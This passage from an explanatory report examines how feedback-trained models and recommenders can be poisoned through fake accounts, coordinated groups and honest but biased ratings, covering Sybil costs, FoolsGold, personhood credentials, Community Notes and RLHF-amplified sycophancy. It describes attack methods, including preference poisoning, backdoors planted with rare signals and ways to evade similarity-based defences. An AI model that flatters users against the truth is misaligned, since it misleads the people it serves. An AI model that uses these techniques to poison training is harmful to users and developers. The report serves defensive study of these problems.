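where ρ is the largest possible gain or loss from one interaction. The guarantee holds for every group whose members follow the protocol, all at the same time and regardless of what everyone else does. Two groups with incompatible tastes can therefore both do well, and neither has to be a majority.

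If k is the number of chances per user, T/N, each dishonest user causes the honest users a total loss of order ρk^(2/3). This grows more slowly than k, so the average loss per interaction falls as people keep using the system. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the loss per dishonest user below order ρk^(1/2), because honest users must have some bad experiences before they can identify who causes them. The bound on the average member's loss is larger for smaller groups. If a tenth of the users belong to the group, the bound is ten times what it would be if everyone did.

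The protocol can satisfy incompatible groups because it makes a separate decision for each pair. When a developer trains one chatbot for everybody, two groups that want opposite answers to the same question can't both get them unless the model adapts to each user. The protocol also assumes that interactions happen one at a time, and its guarantee requires verifiable identities, which a website with free accounts doesn't have. Honest users might sometimes gain by departing from the protocol.

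## One attacker with many accounts

Christiano's protocol needs verifiable identities because anyone who can open a second account gets a second allowance. Every per-account limit has this weakness. Someone with k accounts can do at least k times what the limit allows:

| Limit on one account | One person with 40 accounts |
|---|---|
| Five ratings per training cycle | 200 ratings |
| Clipping with 10,000 users: moves the average update by 0.01% of M | 0.4% of M |
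| User-level privacy with ε = 0.1: multiplies a bad outcome's probability by 1.1 | Multiplies it by 55 |
| Tournesol's voting rule with L = 0.1: moves a score by 0.1 | Moves it by 4 |
| Influence Limiter, planned for ten fake accounts: does 0.1 of net harm | Does 4 of net harm |

A median has no per-account allowance to multiply, but it fails once the attacker's accounts outnumber the honest ones.

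Splitting an attack also makes each account look more ordinary. Suppose a company compares users' ratings with the predictions of a trusted model, and 10% of honest ratings disagree with it. An account with 200 ratings that all disagree would stand out. But the attacker could open 100 accounts and have each one give two hostile ratings and three ordinary ones. About 8% of honest accounts with five ratings would disagree at least twice by chance. If the service had a million honest accounts with five ratings, about 81,000 of them would look as suspicious as the attacker's 100, or more so.

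### Why a server can't count people

A company could try to allow only one account per person, but it has no easy way to tell whether two accounts belong to two people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why by studying peer-to-peer networks, in which computers get information about each other only through messages. A computer can check whether two identities are distinct by asking a trusted authority, running its own tests, or relying on identities it has already accepted.

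To show that two accounts have different owners, a test has to demand something one owner couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. An attacker with 40 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as 40 participants. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can pass it under one name and then use the same computer to pass it again under another. Websites sign people up one at a time, so a puzzle at sign-up adds computing work for each account but doesn't cap the number of accounts an attacker can create.

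Relying on existing members doesn't help much either. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for them, an attacker with q accounts can vouch for as many new ones as he likes.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, one attacker can always pose as many users, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. If each party can hold g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of hostile identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of hostile parties. For example, a rule that can handle 20% hostile accounts can handle only 0.5% hostile people if each of them has 40 accounts.

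A chatbot company is a central authority, but it too knows its users only through messages, so it has to check people itself or rely on somebody who does. Douceur points out that many systems implicitly rely on somebody else. A limit per internet address, for example, relies on the organisations that allocate addresses, and an apparently unrelated change in how they do so can undermine the limit. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it reviewed either recommended certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution.

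### What unlimited accounts would mean for honest raters

The worst-case loss of information from each honest rater, described in the previous section, grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of fake accounts a recommender must withstand. But the logarithm grows without limit as n increases, so Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender that can withstand any number of fake accounts has to ignore everything honest raters contribute.

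A developer can avoid this by making accounts scarce enough to keep n finite. Because the effect of n is logarithmic, even a moderate price for accounts has a limited benefit, but accounts also needn't be extremely scarce. If accounts become a hundred times more expensive, an attacker with a fixed budget can afford a hundredth as many. In the earlier example with Bob and Alice, an honest newcomer would then reach full influence about 14 ratings sooner.

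### What an account costs

Many services require a code sent to a phone number before they activate an account. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of buying this verification for a fake account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper in *Science* that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

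*LLM Hypnosis* used 200 hostile ratings in its standard attack. If a chatbot account cost the same as the average verification, supplying that many would cost:

| Ratings allowed per account | Accounts needed | At the UK price | At the US price | At Japan's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | $1 | $2.60 | $49.30 |
| 5 | 40 | $4 | $10.40 | $197.20 |
| 2 | 100 | $10 | $26 | $493 |
| 1 | 200 | $20 | $52 | $986 |

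Even a limit of one rating per account barely raises the cost of an attack at British or American prices. Japan's higher price protects only services that require a Japanese phone number, since an attacker will otherwise buy accounts wherever they are cheapest.

The real cost is higher. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another. At the 21% success rate, 40 working US accounts would cost about $50 if the attacker paid for every failed attempt. He would also lose any accounts the company noticed and banned. Prices also vary by platform. Verification cost $1.02 on average for WhatsApp but $0.08 for Meta, one of the cheapest platforms.

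In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed people's stated preferences between pairs of answers. In their test on safety training for a language model, reversing 0.3% of the preferences gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100%, and the defences they tried hardly reduced it. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 0.3% is 300, which would take 60 accounts at five comparisons each, or about $16 at the US price. But their attacker could choose which of other people's preferences to reverse, which an ordinary user can't do. Wu and colleagues treat the cost of creating accounts as one of the attacker's main constraints.

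At these prices, using the accounts may cost more than buying them. If each hostile rating requires a three-minute conversation, 200 of them take ten hours. AI agents could do most of this work, and they can vary their wording and imitate a normal user's habits. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. A network that size could supply 5,700 ratings in each training cycle if each account were limited to five. There seems to be no published case of agents manipulating a chatbot through its ratings, so this is a projection. Still, it suggests that developers should rely less on behaviour that looks human and more on things an agent can't get for free, such as a phone, a payment or a real person.

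X already requires a unique phone number from each volunteer who rates Community Notes, which add context to other people's posts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) notes that X says this helps prevent fake accounts from rating in bulk. Yet verifying an X account costs $0.10 on average, according to the Cambridge index.

### Comparing accounts with one another

An attacker's accounts all work towards the same goal, which may make their updates unusually similar. FoolsGold, a defence from Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reduces the influence of accounts that resemble each other:

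1. Add up all the updates that each account has sent so far, to get its history H.
2. Measure the similarity of every two histories by the cosine of the angle between them, H₁ · H₂ / (‖H₁‖ ‖H₂‖). This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Reduce the penalty for an account that resembles a suspicious one but has no very close match of its own, since it may be honest.
4. Calculate α = 1 − s for each account, where s is its highest remaining similarity, and rescale so that the largest α is 1.
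5. Give the account a weight of ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1.

Ignoring the rescaling, an account gets no weight if its highest similarity to any other account is above about 0.62, and full weight if it is below about 0.38. Sending larger updates doesn't help an attacker, because cosine similarity depends only on an update's direction.

Fung and colleagues first showed that one or two hostile participants could defeat ordinary averaging. Ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and the attacker submitted 1s labelled as 7s. The model labelled 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one hostile participant and 96.2% with two, because only one honest participant had any 1s to contradict the attacker. FoolsGold prevented this attack even with 990 hostile participants against the ten honest ones. It works better against larger groups because they produce more close matches, but it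 can't stop a lone attacker, whose submissions have no close matches.

An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can make the accounts' updates less alike. For example, two accounts can add opposite random changes that cancel out in the average. Fung and colleagues largely stopped this by comparing only the weights that matter most to the model's predictions. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can still succeed by sending hostile updates only when the accounts' histories look different. In one setting, this took at least ten fake accounts for each honest participant who opposed the attack.

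*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compared FoolsGold with other defences on a more realistic task. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. The table shows how well the model ranked patients by risk when ten fake hospitals joined. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

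| Defence | Fakes send identical random updates | Fakes train on real records with reversed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.500 | 0.186 |
| Clipping | 0.880 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.892 |
| Checking credentials | 0.873 | 0.873 |

FoolsGold did very well here, but five fakes reduced its score to 0.464 when each added its own random noise. The fake hospitals then resembled each other less than the real ones did, because the real ones were all learning from similar patients. FoolsGold therefore penalised the real hospitals, and within 16 rounds of the attack's start the fakes had all the weight.

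The same problem could affect honest users of a chatbot or keyboard. *ProDiGy* (2025) notes that robust aggregation treats similar updates as a sign of honesty, whereas defences against fake accounts treat them as a sign of collusion. Both could discount the dialect speakers in the earlier keyboard example, because they differ from the majority and all need the same corrections.

Limiting each account's ratings can also make the similarity between hostile accounts harder to detect. Suppose the gradients from any two hostile ratings have a cosine of 0.05, because most of each gradient reflects the wording of a particular conversation. As an account's gradients are added together, the part they share grows faster than the rest, so the similarity between two accounts with t ratings each is about t/(t + 19). With 200 ratings each, the similarity is 0.91. With five, it is only 0.21, well below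 the level at which FoolsGold reduces an account's weight. A developer who caps accounts at five ratings would have to compare larger groups of accounts or keep each account's history for many cycles.

Keeping these histories reduces privacy because the server must see each account's updates, so FoolsGold can't run under secure aggregation. It also compares every pair of accounts, which is easy for the 50 participants in Fung and colleagues' timing tests but takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million accounts.

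### Using people's social connections

Fake accounts can easily befriend each other, but befriending real people takes more effort. Some detection methods therefore look for groups of accounts with few connections to everyone else.

A system can limit the influence of fake accounts by using random walks, which start at an honest account and repeatedly move to a random friend. Suppose 100,000 honest users have 20 friends each, and the attacker has persuaded honest users to accept 1,000 friend requests from fake accounts. At each step, the chance of crossing from the honest users to the fakes is about 1,000 in 2 million, or 0.05%. After ten steps, at most about 0.5% of walks will have reached a fake account. If the system gives accounts influence in proportion to how often walks end there, the fakes share roughly 0.5% of all influence, whether there are a thousand of them or a million.

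This limits the attacker's total influence, which a per-account cap can't do. But the limit depends on how readily people accept requests from strangers. With 20,000 accepted requests, the fake accounts' share of influence could approach 10%. Even 0.5% may be enough on an obscure subject. That share equals the influence of about 500 honest users, so if only one honest user in a thousand rates answers on that subject, the attacker outvotes them five to one.

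Such a method also needs data on who knows whom, which chatbot companies usually don't have and many users would object to sharing. The method gives little influence to people with few online friends, and it can misclassify a small, close-knit community as a group of fake accounts. Fung and colleagues chose not to use such data partly because it can compromise privacy.

### Account age, payment and devices

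A company could ignore feedback from accounts less than 30 days old. This stops someone from opening accounts and attacking on the same day. But an attacker can let a thousand accounts age at once, so he waits no longer for a thousand than for one. The rule needs no extra personal data, though every honest newcomer has to wait too.

If only paying subscribers can influence the model, an attacker has to pay for each account. At $20 a month, 40 accounts cost $800 a month, compared with $10.40 for 40 US phone verifications. Checking only that a user has a payment card is weaker, since one person can get several virtual cards. A company that trains only on paying customers' feedback also ignores people who can't or won't pay, and payment records can reveal customers' identities. Adler and colleagues list subscriptions and card checks among the measures that often fail because they aren't robust,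 inclusive or private enough.

A system could also make influence proportional to money instead of the number of accounts, as some cryptocurrencies do with proof of stake. Splitting $100 among ten accounts then gains the attacker nothing. But this lets rich users outvote poor ones, which is hard to justify for a model that is supposed to serve everybody.

Device attestation uses a key built into a phone to prove that a request comes from genuine hardware, so the company can allow one account per device. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that a suitable phone costs about $25. Multiplying that price by 40 accounts gives a cost of $1,000, but this is a calculation, not evidence of what an attack would cost in practice. Attestation protects against emulated phones, but an attacker can still send dishonest ratings from a genuine one. In Douceur's terms, the manufacturer becomes the trusted authority.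 People who use shared computers or unsupported phones lose their influence, and a permanent device identifier makes users easier to track unless the system hides it from the company. There is little evidence that attestation works as a defence against poisoned feedback.

### Proof of personhood

A more direct solution is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Adler and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed doing this with personhood credentials. A government or other trusted organisation issues a credential after checking that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The check involves something offline, such as an appointment or a passport. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.

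The credential gives each website a different pseudonym for the same person. A chatbot company could recognise a returning user and count their ratings, but it couldn't learn their name or link them to their accounts elsewhere, even with the issuer's help. This would ease the conflict between removing users' names from feedback and limiting what each user contributes.

One person may still be able to hold several accounts, because Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that no single organisation controls who can take part. If a service accepts credentials from four issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can have four accounts. Forty accounts would then take ten people instead of one.

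Someone who wants more accounts can pay people to lend their credentials or hand over accounts they have already verified. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this on a large scale if services let people reuse a credential without limit. Regular re-authentication makes lending harder but annoys honest users. A credential doesn't prevent its owner from letting an AI agent run the account, but it does limit how many accounts one owner can give to agents.

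About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential system based on government documents would shut many of them out at first. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents. People may say less online if they fear somebody can link their credential to their name, even if the cryptography prevents it. A developer could reduce these harms by letting everybody use the model and requiring a credential only for feedback that changes it, but then the model would learn only from people with credentials.

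In the hospital experiment, credentials kept out fake hospitals but didn't stop real ones from submitting harmful updates. Only hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority, which the researchers assumed was honest, could submit updates. Every fake hospital failed the check, even when fakes made up 60% of those trying to take part. But when the two largest real hospitals trained on reversed outcomes, the average score fell to 0.411. Adding median aggregation kept it at 0.893, because the two dishonest hospitals were a minority of the ten. Tertulino and colleagues conclude that credentials should complement robust aggregation, not replace it. Hospitals are a favourable case for credentials, though, because public authorities already license them and they don't need anonymity.

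### Limits on groups of accounts

A developer who can't verify people can limit groups of accounts. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that some systems restrict how many new participants can join in each round. A developer could also give all new accounts together a fixed share of the influence.

Suppose 9,500 established accounts and 500 honest new ones contribute to a training cycle, and the developer gives the new accounts 2% of the total weight between them. An attacker then adds fake new accounts:

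| Fake accounts | Attacker's share with equal weights | Attacker's share with the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1.9% |

If all accounts have equal weight, the attacker's share keeps rising with the number of accounts. Limiting new accounts as a group to 2% keeps the attacker's share from exceeding that level, even if the developer doesn't know which accounts are fake. But 2% of a large dataset may contain enough hostile examples for a backdoor, so the developer should also cap the total number of examples that new accounts supply.

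This protection also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. In this example, they start with less than half their normal weight, and 10,000 fake accounts would reduce that weight by a further factor of 21. An attacker who only wants to silence newcomers could do so for $2,600 at the US price.

An attacker who wants more than 2% has to wait until his accounts are no longer new. If that takes 30 days, 10,000 accounts opened today could all gain full weight together a month from now. The developer could give only 100 accounts full weight per cycle, but if it picked them at random, about 95 would be fakes. Promoting accounts whose feedback has proved accurate would work better, although a patient attacker can earn that record too. He may also try to take over established accounts, and limits on newcomers wouldn't prevent that.

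A company can apply a single allowance to a group of accounts that look linked. They might share a device, payment card or internet address, or submit a burst of similar ratings soon after sign-up. If the company links all 40 of an attacker's accounts and the allowance is five ratings, he can submit five ratings instead of 200. If it links only 90% of his accounts, he needs about 390 accounts to submit 200 ratings, because the 351 linked ones share five and the other 39 each have their own allowance. That raises his bill from $10.40 to about $101 at the US price, and making accounts look unrelated would presumably cost him more.

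A shared limit on linked accounts can also restrict honest people. A university may have a thousand students behind one internet address, and a strict limit would leave them with five ratings between them. The developer could instead let a group's allowance grow with the square root of its size. The thousand students would then count as about 32 separate accounts, and the attacker's 40 linked accounts as about six. Linking accounts also requires the developer to keep data on devices, payments and addresses that it might otherwise delete.

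If similar ratings are enough to link accounts, an attacker could have his accounts copy the ratings of honest users who oppose him, so that the system treats them all as one group and cuts their influence. It is safer to link accounts using evidence that a stranger can't easily imitate, such as a shared payment card.

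## Coordinated groups of real users

If every account belonged to a different person, there would be no fake accounts, but a crowd like the one that baited Tay would still be a problem. Forty people who share a goal can use one account each, obey a limit of five ratings per training cycle, and still supply 200 ratings. People can also be hired to take part without caring about the goal. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, cite research in which hiring 100 real users to boost a profile cost between $0.80 and $3. That is at most three cents per person, less than a Russian phone verification costs, though it pays for a few clicks rather than a long conversation with a chatbot.

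### Why a small group can be enough

Most feedback is sparse and spread over thousands of topics, so a group may face very little opposition on any one question. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how small such a group can be. In its model, a platform trains a classifier on all users' data. A share α of the users agree to add a signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, together with the label they want. They succeed if the classifier later gives that label to anyone who adds the signal.

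A good classifier predicts the most common label among examples that contain the signal. If five outsiders happen to use the same character, six members can outvote them, whether the platform has a thousand users or a million. For a classifier that fits its data perfectly, the group's success rate is at least

1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

where ξ is how often the signal occurs in ordinary data and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those ordinary examples favour another label. If one résumé in 10,000 already contains the signal, then even with Δ = 1 a group of 0.1% of users succeeds at least 90% of the time.

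Hardt and colleagues tested this on résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that predicted each person's skills. The coordinated group inserted a rare dash after every 20 words and changed the skill labels. Fewer than 125 altered résumés out of 25,000 were enough to control the model's output. When members could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, and they couldn't reliably make that skill the model's top prediction. Randomising some of the other labels made this much easier, as the theory predicts, because it weakened the competing signal. More training also helped the group, since a better-trained model learns rare patterns more accurately.

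The group planted a backdoor. No limit on contributions per person would have stopped it, because each member had to change only one résumé.

A stricter cap forces a group to recruit more people. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) cites a long line of social science on why this is hard. The main reason is that people can enjoy the results without doing any of the work. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a selfish person joins only if (1 − γ)S exceeds c, where c is the burden of joining, S is the value of success, and γ is the fraction of that value that outsiders get anyway. A group already large enough to succeed therefore attracts members, while a small one may never get started.

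### Forty people and a "Not Interested" button

De Toni and colleagues studied a recommender that promises to limit how much unwanted content people see. It works as follows:

1. A model gives each video a risk score, the estimated chance that the user will click "Not Interested".
2. The platform hides videos whose risk is above a threshold.
3. It can fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and didn't reject.
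4. It sets the threshold using the records of Q users. If R is the average share of their recommendations that they rejected, it picks the loosest threshold at which (QR + 1)/(Q + 1) is no higher than a target t.

Everyone shares this threshold, so a group that rejects many videos tightens the filter for all users. De Toni and colleagues proved that if K of the Q users coordinate and reject a share r of their recommendations, the expected rate for everyone else is at most t − Kr/(Q + 1), or zero if that is negative.

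With 40 people out of about 4,000 and r = 1%, this lowers the limit by only 0.01 percentage points. But hardly anyone clicks the button. The paper puts the average rate on Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform, at about 0.002%. At that rate, the 40 people would supply five times as many rejections as the other 3,960 combined. Elsewhere the paper describes 0.1% as close to users' real behavior, and at that rate the group would add only about a tenth to the total. Even then, members can choose which videos to reject. If they reject the ones with the lowest risk scores, the filter has to hide nearly every riskier video before it hides those.

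The researchers simulated such groups using real records from Kuaishou. A group of 1% of users, about 40 people, made the ranking up to 20% worse for everyone else by rejecting at most 1% of the videos they saw. The researchers measured ranking quality with nDCG, which is higher when relevant items appear near the top. The paper's formula subtracts one score from another, so "20%" seems to mean 20 points on a 100-point scale.

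To do this much damage, the group needs to know the platform's internal risk scores. Groups that relied on what users can see, such as a video's likes or rank, did little harm when they rejected only 0.1% of videos. When groups rejected 10%, every strategy did noticeable harm. For example, a group of 0.2% of users, about eight people, reduced nDCG by about 10% if they knew the risk scores and 2% if they went by likes. Recall, the share of relevant videos that made it into the top 20, fell by 60% and 10% respectively.

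The formal guarantee held throughout, and other users did see less unwanted content. But they also saw more repeats, which made up 80% of their recommendations in the worst case. An operator who monitored only the quantity the guarantee covered would have thought the system was improving.

The group couldn't suppress a chosen kind of content. When members rejected videos in one category, its exposure fell no more than when they rejected the same number of videos at random, because the filter counts rejections without regard to category. This is reassuring only for systems built the same way. De Toni and colleagues recomputed the threshold but didn't retrain the recommender or the model that produces the risk scores. If a platform also retrained them on the clicks, the rejected videos' risk scores could rise, and the group might succeed in suppressing the category.

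The proposed remedy calculates a separate threshold from each user's own clicks, so a group can spoil only its own recommendations. Against the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4 compared with a shared threshold, and nearly eliminated the repeats. Some of the gain may have come simply from a better fit to each person, since most people reject so little that the filter needed to replace only about 1.5 videos per list. New users would have to start with a default threshold. The approach suits a threshold, which is one number per person, much better than it suits the weights of a chatbot that everyone shares.

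### Fans and their playlists

Unlike the Kuaishou study, *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) retrained the model. The study used a system that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to suggest the next songs for a playlist, and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. Simulated fans tried to promote a new song by adding it once to each playlist they owned.

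The position of the song mattered enormously. In one strategy, fans put it directly after the least popular song in the playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so a single placement could dominate what the model learned about what follows such a song. The table, calculated from the paper's results, gives the share of other people's playlists for which the model then recommended the new song:

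| Fans' share of playlists | Song in a random position | Song after the least popular one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0% | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | 0.34% | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 0.86% | 2.1% |

Groups with less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that occurred equally often, though the absolute numbers were still small. Larger groups did better with a different strategy, placing the song before popular ones. When a group controlled 2% of playlists, the model recommended the song about ten times as often as its share of the data, or for roughly a fifth of all playlists.

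A limit on edits per account can do little to stop a campaign that asks for only one edit per playlist. The side effects were also mild. Even for groups with more than 3% of playlists, less than 15% of the model's recommendations of the new song displaced a relevant song.

### Whether this counts as an attack

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They have in mind gig workers whose jobs depend on a platform's algorithm and who have little other leverage over it. On this view, people may coordinate what they contribute, much as workers may coordinate a strike.

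*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) adds that such campaigns can help everybody. Its model has a mainstream majority and a minority with niche tastes that the recommender fails to learn. Under certain conditions, if some of the majority deliberately engage with niche items, the minority gets better recommendations, nobody gets worse ones, and the platform benefits too. In the paper's experiment on book recommendations, this took 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, so the experiment doesn't show that a small campaign would work. Trying to influence other people's feeds is ordinary behaviour, though, and 32 of the 100 people surveyed for the paper had done it.

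Security researchers describe the same conduct as manipulation. De Toni and colleagues use "collective" and "adversaries" interchangeably, and X's rules forbid coordinated manipulation of the platform. Supporters of collective action also acknowledge that it can be used maliciously, as in *Sync or Sink* (2025), and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that stars could use the playlist trick to crowd out unknown artists. Groups can also interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on their sizes and how far their aims agree.

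The disagreement is partly about who should decide what the model does, and a cap can't settle that, because it treats a union and a group of trolls alike if they give the same feedback. It would be more sensible to base the limit on how much harm a change could do. A fan campaign that gets a song a few extra recommendations does little harm to other listeners, so a streaming service can set a loose limit. If a campaign could make a coding model recommend insecure programs, its motive hardly matters, and the developer should check its claims before training on them.

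The company is also a poor judge of motive, because it has its own interests. A delivery platform may sincerely regard its couriers' campaign against its pay algorithm as an attack. The company could publish its limits on users' influence and give organised groups another way to object, such as a complaint that a person must answer. Otherwise, it can decline to train on their data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) also points out this weakness of collective action.

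### Looking for accounts that act together

A platform can look for coordination without knowing anyone's motive. It counts how often two accounts rate the same items, perhaps within the same hour, and compares the count with what would be expected by chance. If each account rates 20 of 10,000 items at random, two accounts share 0.04 items on average, and the chance that they share five is about 3 in 10 billion. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so roughly 140 pairs would still share five by chance, but a cluster of 40 accounts that all overlap this much with one another would stand out.

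Real people don't choose at random, though. If everyone's 20 ratings fall on the same 100 popular items, two strangers share four on average, so sharing five isn't evidence of coordination. Fans of one singer rate the same songs on the day of a release. A bad software update can annoy a thousand programmers on the same morning, and their complaints may be what the developer needs to hear. The test is best at finding groups that agree about obscure things. These include many groups of attackers, but also people with a rare disease.

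Some evidence suggests that such detection reduces a campaign's reach. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated coordinated accounts on news, film and music recommenders with up to 1,000 users. Rankings based on popularity or recent feedback amplified the accounts' content, while a ranking that took synchronised behaviour into account reduced its reach in every setting they tested. The coordinated accounts were bots, however, so the result doesn't show how often the method would penalise a sincere community. *Sync or Sink* notes that separating organised groups from harmless noise may be difficult in practice. Similarly, De Toni and colleagues note that heavy users of the "Not Interested" button, acting in good faith, may tighten everyone's filter much as the simulated attackers in their study did.

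A positive result is therefore a better reason to examine what the group is promoting than to delete its feedback.

### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

X uses a different test for its Community Notes. It shows a note only if volunteer raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the method, which predicts each rating as

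μ + a + h + v · w

Here μ is the average rating, a is the rater's leniency, v is the rater's viewpoint, and w is the note's slant. The algorithm learns all of these from the ratings alone. The remaining term, h, is the note's helpfulness, which must exceed 0.4.

Suppose two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. All 900 raters in the first camp give a note 1, and all 100 in the second give it 0. The plain average is 0.9. If we ignore leniency and the penalties that keep the learned values small, the formula fits these ratings exactly with μ + h = 0.5 and w = 0.5, so the note's slant accounts for the first camp's higher ratings. Another 9,000 supporters in the first camp would leave h unchanged. If both camps gave the note 1, μ + h would rise to 1.

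This blocks the simplest campaigns, in which like-minded people all vote the same way, but a group can fake a diversity of views. In a simulation by Selvam and colleagues, 100 accounts each rated 100 older notes to appear to hold chosen viewpoints, and the accounts ended up spread across most of the viewpoint range. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of them over the threshold. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes, tested only the core formula. X also looks for cliques of raters and has since added defences against this attack. People who really disagree about politics could still cooperate on something else without faking anything.

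Blocking a note is easier than getting one published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. With only honest raters and a realistic pattern of ratings, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, no helpful notes were published, even though these raters didn't coordinate. The algorithm is designed to remove raters who often disagree with the consensus, but at that point the bad raters had shifted the consensus.

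This bias towards doing nothing has some appeal for a model that learns from feedback, because a rejected change leaves the old behaviour in place. It is less appealing when the old behaviour is bad and a determined minority can block the correction. The method also needs many people to rate the same thing, but most chatbot answers have one reader, so a developer would first have to group similar answers. Also, not every question divides people into two camps. For example, knowing users' political views may help very little in predicting which of them would notice that a program never checks its server's identity.

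## Harmful change driven by honest feedback

Requiring agreement between opposed camps doesn't help when both camps enjoy the same thing, and most people enjoy hearing that they are right. A language model is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with their beliefs even when those are false. Sycophancy is probably the best-known harmful change driven by honest feedback.

### An example with 10,000 honest users

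Suppose a chatbot can respond to business plans either candidly or with flattery. Each of 10,000 users compares one response of each kind, and 5,500 slightly prefer the flattery. Nobody lies or has a second account. Each user's update moves the model by 1 towards flattery or by 1 away from it, and the server combines the updates:

| Rule | Movement towards flattery |
|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.1 |
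| Clipping at M = 1 | 0.1 |
| Clipping at M = 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | 0.125 |
| Median | 1 |

Every rule moves the model towards flattery. Stricter clipping only slows the shift, and the median does worst because it turns a 55% majority into a full step. Removing any one of the 5,500 users who prefer flattery changes the average from 0.1 to 0.0999, so no single user is responsible. User-level differential privacy doesn't help, since its noise isn't biased in any direction. A system that weighted raters by their agreement with the majority would gradually give more weight to people who like flattery.

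A more sophisticated rule of the same kind can't solve this problem. The server would receive the same pattern of updates if the 5,500 preferred an accurate answer to a false one, so a rule that blocked the flattery would also block the accurate answer. The earlier example of the 60 raters and the 40 has the same problem.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

Preference tuning can make a small bias much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the version that relies on a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. With a standard reward model, a 55% preference for flattery becomes a score difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If tuning then works ideally, the language model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

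π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y))

Here π₀ is the probability before tuning, r is the score, and β sets how strongly the developer optimises for it. If the original model flattered users 20% of the time, the tuned model does so 23% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 10 and 93% at β = 20. Ten rounds at β = 1, each starting from the previous round's model, have the same effect as one round at β = 10 if people's preferences stay the same.

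When β is small, tuning makes the model more sycophantic if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Corrections can have the higher average even when people usually prefer agreement. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes in each of nine comparisons and 1% in a tenth. The average log-odds, which determine the difference in scores, are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so training favours correction. At larger β, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make tuning increase sycophancy instead.

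Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They also generated several answers from another model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others.

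So preference tuning doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic, and on most of these prompts it should make it less so. The prompts put pressure on the model, so the 30% to 40% isn't an estimate for everyday questions. But Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone with a misconception will favour answers that share it. Their experiments don't test this conjecture. Chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts, while paid raters often judge answers to other people's.

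### Why sincere ratings mislead

People often reward what pleases them in the moment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was also above average when users' beliefs had actually been distorted, but well below average when their values or actions had been. A plausible explanation is that people notice when they regret an action but not when they believe something false.

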